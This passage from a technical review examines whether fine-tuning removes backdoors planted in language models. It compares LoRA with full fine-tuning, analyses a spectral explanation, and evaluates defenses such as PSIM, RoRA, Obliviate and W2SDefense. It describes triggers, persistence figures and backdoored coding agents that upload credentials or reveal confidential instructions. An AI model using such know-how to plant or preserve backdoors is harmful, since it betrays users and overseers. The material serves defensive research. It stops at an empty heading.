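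Zhao and colleagues built a defense that relies on the persistence of backdoors, the Poisoned Sample Identification Module (PSIM). The user trains a second copy of the poisoned model on the clean dataset with randomly assigned labels, normally using P-tuning v1. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so on a two-label task the copy's confidence on ordinary inputs ends up near 50%. Its confidence on triggered inputs stays high because the training has not broken the link between the trigger and the target label. At test time, the user discards any input on which the copy's confidence exceeds about 0.7 and passes the rest to the real classifier.

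For LLaMA fine-tuned on SST-2 with LoRA, PSIM cut the attack success rate (ASR) of the fixed-sentence trigger from 100% to zero and lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 94.5%. It worked less well on BERT, where ASR fell from 100% to 17.8% and accuracy from 92.5% to 86.3%. Against the syntactic trigger, when the attacker had the user's data, PSIM only reduced LLaMA's ASR after LoRA from 98.6% to 55.3%. PSIM is a filter, so the classifier behind it remains poisoned.

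Tests of PSIM on BERT with the rare word compared detectors trained with full fine-tuning, P-tuning v1 and LoRA. The fully fine-tuned detector caught the most triggered inputs but also discarded somewhat more clean ones. It reduced the ASR of a LoRA classifier from 99.7% to 3.6%, compared with 7.9% for the P-tuning v1 detector and 15.4% for the LoRA detector. If updating every weight were enough to erase a backdoor, the fully fine-tuned detector should have performed worst. Training on random labels evidently left the trigger's effect on confidence largely in place, so what the model learns during full fine-tuning may matter as much as how many weights can change.

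### How reliable the comparison is

The accuracy figures on the sentiment tasks mostly rule out the possibility that LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning. In the fixed-sentence test on SST-2, LLaMA reached 96.1% with LoRA and 94.0% with full fine-tuning, and RoBERTa reached 95.7% and 95.6%. LoRA lagged on CoLA, where BERT scored 79.9% in the rare-word test against 83.3% for full fine-tuning. But equal accuracy doesn't mean that the two methods changed the model equally, especially if the poisoned model could already do much of the task.

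The learning rates are a bigger problem. Zhao and colleagues give a range of 0.00002 to 0.002 "for different fine-tuning strategies", but don't say which rate each method used or how long it trained. They also found that the learning rate was the only setting that noticeably affected ASR. Luong and Chen, who say their settings follow this work, trained BERT and RoBERTa for 20 passes through the data and LLaMA for five, and chose among three learning rates to make sure that training converged. A rate chosen that way may be well below the highest rate that preserves accuracy, which is the one a user would want for removing a backdoor.

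There is also no ASR from a clean model for comparison. Full fine-tuning may have removed RoBERTa's backdoor completely, since the remaining 9.4% ASR is close to the 8.9% that Li and colleagues report for an unpoisoned BERT. The missing baseline matters less for LoRA's sentiment results, because a working sentiment classifier would not label nearly every positive review containing "mn" as negative.

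The main tables also give one number per condition, with no spread across random seeds, so it is hard to judge how much a repeat might differ. Two extra models, MPT-7B and Vicuna-7B (a chat model made by fine-tuning LLaMA), give some idea. With the rare word on SST-2, ASR after full fine-tuning was 32.8% for MPT-7B, 98.6% for Vicuna-7B and 33.7% for LLaMA itself. After LoRA, it was 100% for all three. A gap of 60 points in the same direction across several models is unlikely to be noise, but the 12-point gaps for the syntactic trigger on BERT and RoBERTa could be.

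Luong and Chen's main table shows the same gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning because it takes its figures for both methods from Zhao and colleagues, as the appendix explains. The two papers therefore contain only one measurement of the gap. Luong and Chen did train their own LoRA adapters to test their spectral theory, and on LLaMA the rare word's ASR stayed near its maximum unless they scaled the adapter up considerably. This result supports only the LoRA half of the comparison.

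Their new measurements of LoRA variants complicate the picture. PiSSA and OLoRA start the adapter from directions in the original weights instead of from zero, and DoRA trains the length and direction of the weight vectors separately. For BERT with the rare word on SST-2, the results were:

| Method | ASR after clean training |
|---|---|
| LoRA | 99.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | 77.6% |
| DoRA | 56.1% |
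| PiSSA | 42.6% |
| OLoRA | 35.1% |

All three variants removed more of this backdoor than full fine-tuning. The comparison favors them, because Luong and Chen report the best of several runs for the variants but copied the other two figures. The advantage didn't carry over to other conditions. On RoBERTa with the same trigger, the variants left an ASR of 66% to 85%, compared with 13.8% for full fine-tuning. With the fixed-sentence trigger, ASR stayed at or above 97% on SST-2 for every variant and model. Still, the BERT result is some evidence against the view that an adapter is too small to remove a backdoor. DoRA uses the same kind of low-rank update as LoRA, so a drop from 99.7% to 56.1% points to differences in how the models were trained.

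### Models that write text or take actions

A backdoor in a generative model may have to produce a whole command or message, not just one of a classifier's few labels, which gives fine-tuning more places to disrupt it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested such a backdoor in Qwen coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. A trigger comment in the code made the agent upload a file of credentials to the attacker. After 3,000 steps of clean training on successful programming sessions, the attack success rate had fallen from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. They did not run LoRA for comparison.

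These agents forgot far more than the signal explanation alone would predict. Zhan and colleagues measured the gradient overlap from Kurita and colleagues' formula and found that clean training worked against the backdoor from the start in all three models. One likely reason is that the agent learns from the clean sessions to issue normal commands in the same situations where the backdoor makes it issue a malicious one.

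A second training stage, which used reinforcement learning, barely changed the ASRs (7%, 20% and 8%). This is what we would expect if the size explanation is right, because the learning rate was at most a hundredth of the first stage's, but the two stages also differed in other ways.

New data helped more than repetition. Another 3,100 steps on the same sessions reduced the 7-billion-weight agent's ASR only from 20% to 17%. When the researchers continued from near that point with sessions the agent had not seen, a similar number of steps cut the ASR to 2%. The new sessions were failed attempts at the tasks, so novelty may not be the only reason for the larger drop.

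The relationship between the attacker's data and the user's also matters here. In an earlier version of the experiment, where some data overlapped, the 3-billion-weight agent still had an ASR of 49% after clean training, and the 7-billion-weight agent had 40%. Very few complete sessions appeared in both the poisoning data and the user's data, so direct reuse of examples can't explain much of the difference. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) fine-tuned poisoned agents on clean examples from the same source as the poisoned examples. ASR stayed above 90% on τ-Bench, a test of customer service tasks, and at 100% on WebArena, a test of tasks on websites.

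Fine-tuning on unrelated data does not reliably remove a backdoor either. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor triggered by the length of the input made the model reveal its confidential instructions. The researchers installed the backdoor using programming data and then fine-tuned the model on AG News. The attack success rate fell to about 40%, while accuracy on the news task was within 0.2 points of a clean model's.

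Fine-tuning weakened backdoors more in robot-control models. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, fine-tuned poisoned versions of OpenVLA-7B on clean demonstrations and found average attack success rates (ASRs) of 8% to 32% for three existing attacks. They calculated ASR from how much the trigger reduced the robot's success at its task, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with those for text. But ASRs vary so widely across all of these models, from 2% to 100%, that comparing a LoRA result from one experiment with a full fine-tuning result from another gives almost no evidence about which method removes backdoors better.

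## A spectral explanation of why LoRA keeps the backdoor

Zhao and colleagues attributed LoRA's weak effect on backdoors to the small number of weights it trains. Luong and Chen disagree in a January 2026 preprint. They argue that a LoRA update fails to remove a backdoor because its singular values are too small and it points in the wrong directions, and that low rank is not the main cause.

An adapter could disable a backdoor in two ways. It could cancel the attacker's change to the weights, but the user would have to find that change first, which is hard without knowing the trigger. Or it could strengthen the evidence for the correct label enough to outweigh the trigger, which would still push the model toward the attacker's label. Luong and Chen call this second way "task dominance", and their theory covers only that.

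### Size is different from rank

A matrix that multiplies the first coordinate of a vector by 3 and the second by 0.5 has singular values 3 and 0.5. Its spectral norm, the most it can stretch any vector, is 3.

An adapter's rank is the number of its nonzero singular values, so it doesn't limit their size. Multiplying an adapter by ten makes its singular values ten times larger and leaves its rank unchanged, so a rank-1 adapter can have a larger spectral norm than a rank-256 adapter.

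### The scaling threshold

Luong and Chen prove their main result for a simple model, a single matrix W that turns an input vector into one score per label. The model picks the highest-scoring label. LoRA changes the matrix to W + sΔW, where ΔW is the adapter's product BA and s is the multiplier. During training s equals α/r, but the user can change it afterwards.

One of their test sentences is "this is simply the most fun you'll ever have with a documentary!" After LoRA training, their model called it negative with 97% confidence once they had inserted the trigger "mn". Let x be the vector for a positive review like this one and t the vector for the same review with the trigger, both scaled to length 1. For any matrix V, define

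m(V, x) = (V's score for the correct label) − (V's score for the attacker's label)

The triggered margin M(t) is this difference for the whole model on the triggered review. The backdoor works when M(t) is negative. Because the scores add up,

M(t) = m(W, t) + s · m(ΔW, t)

The spectral norm limits both terms. The output of V has a length of at most σ(V), its spectral norm, and two coordinates of a vector can differ by at most √2 times its length. So m(V, x) always lies between −√2 σ(V) and √2 σ(V). Write σ_pre for the spectral norm of W and σ_Δ for that of ΔW. Three fractions then describe how much of the possible range the backdoor and the adapter use:

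- ρ_bd is the backdoor's strength. On the triggered review, W favors the attacker's label by ρ_bd √2 σ_pre.
- ρ_cl is the update's clean alignment. On the normal review, ΔW favors the correct label by at least ρ_cl √2 σ_Δ.
- ρ_tr is the update's trigger alignment. Adding the trigger changes ΔW's contribution by at most ρ_tr √2 σ_Δ.

At worst, the trigger subtracts its full effect from the adapter's support for the correct label:

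m(ΔW, t) ≥ ρ_cl √2 σ_Δ − ρ_tr √2 σ_Δ = ρ_eff √2 σ_Δ, where ρ_eff = ρ_cl − ρ_tr

Adding the contribution of the poisoned weights, −ρ_bd √2 σ_pre, gives

M(t) ≥ √2 (s ρ_eff σ_Δ − ρ_bd σ_pre)

If ρ_eff is positive, the right-hand side is positive whenever

s > s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

Above s*, the correct label outscores the attacker's label. In a task with more than two labels, some third label could still win.

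Suppose σ_pre is 20, σ_Δ is 0.5, ρ_bd is 0.3, ρ_cl is 0.6 and ρ_tr is 0.2. Then ρ_eff is 0.4 and s* = (0.3/0.4) × (20/0.5) = 30. Luong and Chen trained their BERT and RoBERTa adapters with rank 8 and α = 16, so s was 2. Leaving out the common factor √2, the poisoned weights contribute −6 to the margin, and at s = 2 the adapter is guaranteed to add only 0.4. At s = 30 it adds at least 6, just enough to cancel the backdoor. An adapter with twice the spectral norm and the same alignments would need only s = 15.

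### A reversed inequality in the preprint

The derivation works if ρ_bd is the backdoor's exact strength or an upper limit on it. However, Luong and Chen assume that W favors the attacker's label by at least ρ_bd √2 σ_pre. Their proof in the appendix uses "at most" instead, so the result doesn't follow from the assumption.

If the backdoor's true strength in the example is 0.9, the lower bound ρ_bd = 0.3 still holds, and the formula still gives a threshold of 30. But at s = 30 the adapter may add only 6 to the margin while the poisoned weights subtract 18, so the backdoor still works. Luong and Chen justify their assumption by noting that all their poisoned models had an attack success rate (ASR) above 95%. A high ASR shows that the backdoor is strong enough to work, but it doesn't put an upper limit on the backdoor's strength.

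Reversing the inequality in the assumption repairs the proof. A user who doesn't know the backdoor's strength can replace ρ_bd with 1, because no backdoor can use more than the full range. The safe condition is then

s > σ_pre / (ρ_eff σ_Δ)

which gives 100 in the example.

The assumption as printed does lead to another useful result. Exceeding s* guarantees that the backdoor fails, but staying below s* doesn't guarantee that it survives, and survival is what Luong and Chen want to explain. Suppose W favors the attacker's label by at least ρ_bd √2 σ_pre. The adapter can add at most s √2 σ_Δ to the margin, however well it points, so the backdoor must survive whenever

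s < ρ_bd σ_pre / σ_Δ

With the original numbers, this limit is 12, far above the trained value of 2. A small spectral norm alone would then explain why LoRA fails.

The proof doesn't show whether low rank is a handicap in the much larger matrices inside a language model, because it covers only a classifier with two labels. That classifier's matrix has two rows, so its rank is at most 2, and a rank-8 adapter can represent every update that full fine-tuning could make to it. The absence of rank from these formulas therefore seems to support the claim that low rank is not the problem only for matrices this small.

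### How weak real adapters are

The adapters' small spectral norms in BERT and RoBERTa fit the theory, but the ratio σ_pre/σ_Δ is only part of the formula. Luong and Chen report no values for the three fractions and don't compute s* for any real model.

The ratio can also exaggerate how much the adapter has to overcome, because a pretrained matrix may have a few singular values much larger than the rest. Xie and Alanwar found that the largest singular value in one type of OLMo-2 attention matrix was 3.7 times the top of the main group. If the trigger doesn't use the direction associated with that value, σ_pre is large but ρ_bd is small, and the backdoor may be easier to outweigh than the ratio implies.

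A better test is to enlarge a trained adapter and see when the backdoor stops working. Luong and Chen did this for LLaMA with the rare-word trigger on SST-2, a film-review task. ASR stayed near its maximum at small and moderate values of s, then dropped sharply. At s = 128, which is 128 times the trained strength (rank 16, α = 16), clean accuracy had fallen too.

The formula predicts this sharp drop, which is good evidence that the adapter's size can limit its effect on the backdoor, though the loss of accuracy makes the evidence less convincing. In this task the attacker wants positive reviews labeled negative, so a damaged model that labels every review positive would have an ASR of zero and an accuracy of about 50%. The useful range is where ASR has fallen but clean accuracy hasn't, and it may be narrow for plain LoRA.

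Enlarging an adapter this much would probably ruin a model that has to write text. Xie and Alanwar enlarged math adapters that had no backdoor and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, where higher values mean worse predictions. For a rank-256 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose from 7.2 at the trained strength to 13.7 at twice that strength and 15,562 at four times. Mistral-7B broke down sooner, with perplexity rising from 9.7 to 9,092 at twice the trained strength. A rank-16 instruction adapter on Qwen2.5-7B was much more robust, with a perplexity of 7.8 at four times its trained strength, but four times is still far from 128.

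The size of an adapter's update also depends on how long and how aggressively the user trains it. *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) found that the spectral norm of LoRA updates in RoBERTa-base grew during training on a paraphrase task. Capping the singular values preserved about three times as much of the performance that fine-tuning otherwise destroyed. Larger singular values therefore seem to cause more forgetting, at least of ordinary knowledge. A higher learning rate might enlarge them enough to weaken a backdoor too, but Luong and Chen don't report how plain LoRA's ASR varied with the rate.

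### Weak evidence about direction

The second part of the explanation is the update's direction. Luong and Chen suggest that ρ_cl is small because the poisoned models can already do much of the task, which leaves the adapter little to learn. Before fine-tuning, BERT with the rare-word backdoor correctly classified 76% of SST-2 sentences and 86% of CR product reviews. LLaMA on SST-2 is a clear counterexample, because it started at chance and still kept its backdoor.

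They also suggest that ρ_tr is too large because LoRA updates partly follow directions in the poisoned weights that respond to the trigger. As evidence, they compared each update's leading direction with the 32 strongest directions of the pretrained matrix and found that the highest cosine similarity was low but above zero. But in BERT-large, whose vectors have 1,024 coordinates, the highest similarity between a random direction and 32 others is also typically about 0.07. The 32 strongest directions also may not be related to the trigger.

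The results for PiSSA, a LoRA variant, count somewhat against this idea. PiSSA starts the adapter from the strongest directions of the pretrained matrix, which should make its alignment with a backdoor worse. But on BERT with the rare word, it left a lower ASR than LoRA on all three datasets. On CR, the ASR was 83% with PiSSA, 93% with LoRA and 99% with DoRA, another variant.

With the sentence trigger, the variants did little better on CR and CoLA than on SST-2. Their best result was an ASR of 55%, for OLoRA on CR with RoBERTa. Luong and Chen don't report the variants' singular values or alignments, so the spectral theory doesn't yet explain why the variants sometimes did better than LoRA.

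### RoRA

Luong and Chen used the theory to design RoRA (regularized low-rank adaptation), which keeps the poisoned weights frozen but changes how the adapter trains. It has three parts.

During training, RoRA applies dropout to the pretrained weights' contribution, randomly switching off about 10% of it. Because the adapter can rely less on those weights, it has to learn more of the clean task itself, which should raise ρ_cl. After training, the pretrained weights contribute fully again.

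RoRA also adds a penalty to the training loss to keep the adapter away from the pretrained directions, which should lower ρ_tr. If U and V contain the output and input directions of the pretrained matrix, the penalty is

λ (‖UᵀB‖² + ‖AV‖²)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries and λ is usually 10. As written, this formula doesn't do what Luong and Chen intend when the pretrained matrix is square and has full rank. U and V then contain every possible direction, and the penalty equals λ(‖B‖² + ‖A‖²). That is ordinary weight decay, which shrinks the adapter equally in all directions. To steer the adapter away from particular directions, U and V would have to contain only some of them, such as the strongest, and the formula doesn't include this restriction.

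Finally, RoRA enlarges the trained adapter in the top three layers by setting

s = σ_pre / σ_Δ

for each matrix, so that the adapter's spectral norm matches that of the pretrained weights. This exceeds s* only if ρ_eff is larger than ρ_bd. Luong and Chen expect their regularization to bring ρ_eff close to 1, but they don't measure it.

They tested some of these parts separately on SST-2. The ASRs (in percent) were:

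| Model and trigger | LoRA | Dropout only | Penalty only | All three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, rare word | 99.7 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.5 |
| RoBERTa, fixed sentence | 87.1 | 65.7 | 93.8 | 17.1 |
| LLaMA, rare word | 100 | 23.0 | 77.5 | 2.3 |
| LLaMA, fixed sentence | 100 | 12.8 | 98.4 | 11.9 |

Dropout accounts for most of the reduction in ASR in three of the four cases. The penalty helps against the rare-word trigger but does almost nothing by itself against the sentence trigger. The comparison doesn't show how much the larger spectral norm contributes, because it includes no model with only the enlargement or with everything except the enlargement. In the separate scaling test on LLaMA, RoRA needed a much smaller s than plain LoRA to reduce ASR, and its accuracy was stable over a wide range of s.

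Dropout might also help for reasons outside the theory. An adapter trained with parts of the poisoned model missing could learn to correct errors in the pretrained weights' output, including errors caused by the trigger. Measuring σ_Δ and ρ_cl with and without dropout would show whether dropout works as Luong and Chen propose.

### Where RoRA works and where it fails

On the two sentiment tasks, RoRA left a lower ASR than full fine-tuning in 11 of 12 comparisons:

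| Model and trigger | SST-2, full | SST-2, RoRA | CR, full | CR, RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, rare word | 77.6 | 7.5 | 43.2 | 2.7 |
| BERT, fixed sentence | 68.2 | 10.5 | 27.7 | 1.5 |
| RoBERTa, rare word | 13.8 | 6.5 | 46.1 | 7.3 |
| RoBERTa, fixed sentence | 9.4 | 17.1 | 20.3 | 4.8 |
| LLaMA, rare word | 33.7 | 2.3 | 99.6 | 4.4 |
| LLaMA, fixed sentence | 14.2 | 11.9 | 90.2 | 10.2 |

Clean accuracy changed little. On SST-2, BERT with the rare-word trigger scored 92.5%, compared with 92.0% for LoRA, while LLaMA lost about two points. The extra computation added 6 to 15 milliseconds to training steps that took 84 to 94 milliseconds with LoRA.

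These results are strong evidence that a low-rank adapter has enough capacity to disable a backdoor. RoRA used the same ranks as plain LoRA, 8 on BERT and RoBERTa and 16 on LLaMA. The results don't show that plain LoRA would fail equally at every rank, because Luong and Chen varied the rank only for RoRA. On RoBERTa with the rare-word trigger, RoRA's ASR stayed low at ranks from 4 to 32 and rose slightly at rank 64. Because they kept α at 16, changing the rank also changed the multiplier used in training, which fell from 4 at rank 4 to 0.25 at rank 64.

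A larger multiplier during training didn't always lower ASR. At rank 8, ASR was around 10% or lower for α between 16 and 64 but 69.2% at α = 128, where clean accuracy was also lower. The formula treats the update as fixed while s changes, whereas in training a different multiplier leads the optimizer to a different update, so this result doesn't contradict the formula.

On CoLA, RoRA reduced the rare word's ASR to 4.9% for BERT and 5.7% for RoBERTa, but it was still 30.2% for LLaMA. With the sentence trigger, ASR was still 60.1% for BERT and 74.9% for RoBERTa. Even the low figures aren't clearly a success, because "mn" does make a sentence ungrammatical, so a model with an ASR of 5% arguably gives the wrong answer on the other 95%.

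Combining RoRA with other LoRA variants also gave uneven results. On RoBERTa with the rare word, adding RoRA to DoRA cut ASR from 66.2% to 6.2% on SST-2. On LLaMA with the fixed sentence, the same combination still had an ASR of 75.1% on SST-2 and 89.2% on CR. PiSSA with RoRA had an ASR of 94.4% on CR. Luong and Chen describe RoRA as a general enhancer for LoRA variants, but these cases don't support that description.

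It is also unclear how well an ordinary user could tune it. With 5% dropout instead of 10%, LLaMA's rare-word ASR on SST-2 was 54.1%. With 30% dropout, accuracy fell to 88.6% and ASR rose sharply. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't measure ASR, so they couldn't tell that 5% was too little. Luong and Chen selected the dropout rate by grid search and report the best of several runs, so a typical user might get worse results.

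Like any adapter on a poisoned model, RoRA may only suppress the backdoor, which might then return with a little more training. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tested this for defenses that edit a poisoned adapter on a clean base model. Several reached an ASR of zero, but one pass over five poisoned examples brought it back to between 92% and 100%. The clean base model was still at zero after the same pass, so the edited adapters had kept some of the backdoor. After two passes the clean model also reached 100%, so only the first pass distinguishes a hidden backdoor from a newly learned one. Luong and Chen report no such retraining test for RoRA.

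### Whether size explains the gap with full fine-tuning

The scaling threshold also applies to full fine-tuning, where the tuned matrix is W + ΔW with s equal to 1. If LoRA keeps backdoors because the spectral norm of its updates is too small, full fine-tuning should produce updates with a larger norm, or at least better-aligned ones. Luong and Chen don't report singular values for full fine-tuning, so they haven't tested this part of the explanation.

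*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) treats a rank-r LoRA update as an approximation to the best rank-r copy of the full update. That copy keeps the r largest singular values and drops the rest, so its total size, the square root of the sum of squared singular values, is smaller than the full update's. Its spectral norm, which is the largest singular value, stays the same. On this assumption, LoRA updates should be smaller than full fine-tuning updates but have the same spectral norm, so the spectral norm couldn't explain why the two methods' ASRs differ.

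Measurements on larger models fit the size explanation even less well. When Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the updates spread over about 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama. The strongest part of each update outside the leading pretrained directions reached a median of only 0.5% of the threshold for intruder dimensions in Qwen and 0.8% in Llama. A rank-256 LoRA adapter on Llama had to be scaled to only 1.74 times its trained strength to reach the median layer's threshold, although the LoRA and full updates were similar in total size.

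If poisoned classifiers behave the same way, LoRA has the larger spectral norm and, by the formula, should weaken backdoors more than full fine-tuning when the alignments are equal. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite in nearly every comparison. The evidence isn't decisive, because the models whose norms were measured had no backdoors and learned math rather than classification. Xie and Alanwar also left out the part of each update along the leading pretrained directions, which could be larger in full fine-tuning.

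Full fine-tuning has other ways to weaken a backdoor in a deep network. The trigger's signal passes through many layers, and small changes in each could add up to a large one. An update spread over hundreds of directions is also more likely to affect the ones the backdoor uses. The single-matrix proof doesn't cover either possibility, and Luong and Chen list the extension to nonlinear models as future work.

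Fu and Gao showed that updates with identical singular values can have very different effects on a backdoor. They started with an adapter trained on harmless data, which made a small Qwen model harder to poison. After two passes over five poisoned examples, the ASR was 41.7% with the adapter and 100% without it. When they randomly rotated the adapter's output directions, leaving every singular value the same, the ASR rose to 100%. Only the directions had changed, so the protection can't have come from the adapter's size alone. The experiment didn't test whether an adapter could remove an existing backdoor.

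## Defences that remove backdoors by training only the adapter

If LoRA leaves backdoors in place because it trains too few weights, changing the training objective without training more weights shouldn't remove them. But RoRA disabled backdoors with adapters of rank 8 and 16, which is evidence against this explanation. Three other defenses also freeze the downloaded weights, and each changes the training loss differently. Only one of them clearly uses an adapter of ordinary size, so the other two are weaker tests of the explanation.

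### Obliviate: larger adapter weights and flatter attention

*Obliviate* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2024) defends against attackers who, unlike those discussed so far, choose neither a task nor a target label. Their "task-agnostic" backdoors corrupt the vector that a model like BERT computes to represent a whole text. In an attack called POR, a trigger such as "cf" makes the model output a vector that the attacker chose in advance. Any classifier that the user later trains gets nearly the same vector for every text with that trigger, so it gives them all the same label.

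Obliviate adds two terms to the ordinary task loss:

L = L_task − λ₁ Σ‖W_p‖ + λ₂ Σ‖a_h‖

The first sum runs over the adapter's matrices A and B, so training now rewards larger adapter weights. The second runs over the model's attention heads. The scores a_h describe how much the summary vector draws on each token, and they add up to 1. Their norm is smallest when attention is even. For a text of 16 tokens, the norm is 0.25 with even attention and 1 with all attention on one token. In poisoned models, triggers attract unusually high attention, so flattening attention should weaken them even though the training texts contain no triggers.

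The defender needs clean data for the task but doesn't need a second model or knowledge of the trigger. They try a short list of values for λ₁ and λ₂ and choose the largest that lower validation accuracy by no more than 2%.

For RoBERTa, Kim and colleagues used rank-16 adapters on the query and value matrices only, which amount to 0.47% of the model's parameters. The results (in percent) were:

| Attack and task | ASR, plain LoRA | ASR, Obliviate | Accuracy, plain LoRA | Accuracy, Obliviate |
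|---|---|---|---|---|
| POR, SST-2 | 100 | 9.0 | 93.3 | 91.2 |
| POR, AG News | 100 | 2.7 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| NeuBA, SST-2 | 100 | 9.0 | 94.3 | 92.2 |
| NeuBA, AG News | 98.5 | 3.4 | 92.7 | 90.9 |
| BadPre, SST-2 | 50.9 | 5.1 | 94.6 | 91.7 |
| BadPre, AG News | 76.8 | 2.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

NeuBA also trains the model to produce a fixed vector when the input contains a trigger, while BadPre trains it to predict random words. The attack success rate (ASR) is strict here, because an attack counts as successful if any one of six triggers changes the label. Some of the remaining 9% ASR on SST-2 is probably ordinary error, since the defended classifier also gets about 9% of normal reviews wrong.

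This is strong evidence against the capacity explanation. Plain LoRA and Obliviate trained the same number of weights, in the same places, on the same data, but the ASR was 100% with plain LoRA and 9% with Obliviate. The result also counts against the reach explanation, at least for these backdoors, because the poisoned MLP matrices had no adapters and stayed frozen.

The size explanation does better. Kim and colleagues tracked the norm of the added weights during training on SST-2. Without the defense it stayed far below that of the poisoned weights. With the defense the norm grew, and the ASR fell as it did. They conclude that starting from small weights leaves a model vulnerable to backdoors. They didn't test larger starting weights alone, and the attention term was active in the same runs, so the tracking doesn't settle what caused the drop. A separate test on RoBERTa, with backdoors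 aimed at SST-2 in particular, is more informative because it used each term separately. The ASRs after LoRA training (in percent) were:

| Trigger | Plain LoRA | Attention term only | Weight term only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 100 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| Syntactic | 94.2 | 56.1 | 34.8 | 34.0 |
| Writing style | 100 | 99.1 | 26.3 | 22.4 |

Enlarging the adapter's weights was enough to disable the word backdoor and accounted for most of the effect against the other two. The attention term helped little against the style trigger, which has no single word for the model to attend to. Together the two terms lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 3.2 points in this test, and by 1.3 points on a RoBERTa with no backdoor.

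Training can always lower the weight term of the loss by making the weights larger, so training never converges, and running it for too long damages the model. Kim and colleagues stop after the usual number of passes, which is 30 for LoRA.

Obliviate worked less well in some other settings. On BERT-base with LoRA and the defense, POR still had an ASR of 55.8% on SST-2, but only 7.4% on AG News. With the larger BERT, its ASR on SST-2 was 3.8%. On SQuAD, where the model answers questions by picking out a phrase from a passage, POR's triggers lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 63.8 points with plain LoRA and by 28.8 points with the defense.

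Of the three defenses, only Obliviate was tested against attackers who knew about it. They enlarged the poisoned model's own weights and trained its triggers to attract less attention. On SST-2, these changes barely raised the ASR with Obliviate, to 10.6%. The changes also weakened the attack, since its ASR against plain LoRA fell from 100% to 66.3%.

### W2SDefense: copying a small clean model

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, propose W2SDefense, which uses a clean model to guide the poisoned one. Zhao also led the earlier comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning that produced the capacity explanation. The user downloads a small trusted model to act as the teacher, such as BERT with 110 million weights, and trains all of it on clean task data. The user then trains the large poisoned model with LoRA on the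 same data, using a three-part loss. The first part rewards correct labels, the second rewards matching the teacher's output probabilities, and the third penalizes the squared distance between the two models' final hidden vectors. An extra linear layer on the teacher gives these vectors the same number of dimensions.

The ASRs (in percent) on LLaMA3-8B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Trigger and model | SST-2, plain LoRA | SST-2, W2SDefense | AG News, plain LoRA | AG News, W2SDefense |
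|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word, LLaMA3 | 99.78 | 2.20 | 83.60 | 7.07 |
| Rare word, Vicuna | 99.78 | 6.27 | 98.00 | 9.33 |
| Rare word, Qwen2.5 | 92.85 | 7.04 | 98.53 | 6.80 |
| Fixed sentence, LLaMA3 | 99.89 | 9.79 | 90.67 | 8.67 |
| Fixed sentence, Vicuna | 90.21 | 10.01 | 91.60 | 32.80 |
| Fixed sentence, Qwen2.5 | 83.06 | 10.89 | 99.47 | 8.40 |
| Syntactic, LLaMA3 | 17.27 | 15.62 | 94.80 | 37.60 |
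| Syntactic, Vicuna | 17.38 | 14.41 | 95.20 | 46.80 |
| Syntactic, Qwen2.5 | 24.64 | 17.05 | 77.60 | 16.40 |

Every model poisoned with the syntactic backdoor on SST-2 started with an ASR above 90%, so plain LoRA on clean data surprisingly disabled most of the backdoor without any defense. In the earlier comparison, the same kind of backdoor still had a 71% ASR after LoRA on the original LLaMA. The newer experiment used different models and a different adapter rank, so it isn't clear which change explains the better result.

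W2SDefense provides little evidence about small adapters because Zhao and colleagues used rank 512. On a 4096 by 4096 matrix, a rank-512 adapter trains 25% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, compared with 0.8% at rank 16. When they varied the rank, plain LoRA kept the backdoor even at high ranks, which the capacity explanation does not predict. With W2SDefense, however, ASR fell rapidly as the rank rose. Extra parameters therefore seem to help once the loss pushes the model to change. Zhao and colleagues don't report the multiplier α/r, so a higher rank may also have changed the size of the update.

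Most of the benefit came from matching the hidden vectors. With the fixed-sentence trigger on SST-2, LLaMA3's attack success rate was 99.9% when it trained on labels alone, 84.3% when it also matched the teacher's probabilities, and 5.4% when it matched the hidden vectors instead of the probabilities. Zhao and colleagues use information theory to argue that the defense makes the model's internal features more informative about the correct label. But they state this as an inequality without deriving it, and the inequality concerns clean inputs, so it doesn't explain what happens when the trigger is present.

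A simpler explanation is that matching BERT's final vectors requires a much larger change to the poisoned model than training on labels alone. The model already classifies reviews well, so the labels alone would change it little. But its final vectors have nothing in common with BERT's, so matching them means rebuilding the representation through which the backdoor affects the output. Measuring the size of the updates with and without the vector-matching part of the loss would test this explanation.

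The paper also compares LoRA with a baseline called "Fine-tuning", which is presumably full fine-tuning, since the tables list it separately from LoRA. With the rare-word trigger on SST-2, this baseline's ASR was 7.4% on LLaMA3 and 17.4% on Vicuna, compared with 99.8% for LoRA on both. On Qwen2.5, it was 80.7%, compared with 92.9% for LoRA. As in the earlier comparison, the advantage of updating every weight was large on some models and small on others.

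W2SDefense also worked on models that write text. In one test, the backdoor made Qwen2.5 summarize radiology reports as "no special concern needed". LoRA on clean data left an ASR of 95.6%, and the defense reduced it to 0.2%. In a test on math problems, where the attacker wanted the answer to be 0, the defended model's ASR was about 3%. The defender would also need to trust the teacher for the summaries, which was a smaller model with the same architecture as the student.

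Across the 27 combinations of trigger, model and classification task, the defense lowered accuracy by at most 2.8 points compared with plain LoRA, and sometimes improved it. The need for a clean teacher is more demanding. On sentiment classification, a user who has one may not need the poisoned model, because a clean BERT scored 92.9% on film reviews in Kurita and colleagues' experiment, compared with 94% to 97% for the defended models here.

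Zhao and colleagues didn't test the defence against attackers who know about it. An obvious approach for such an attacker would be to poison the teacher, and the same group has published an attack in which a poisoned small model passes its backdoor to a larger one.

### CROW: keeping the layers consistent

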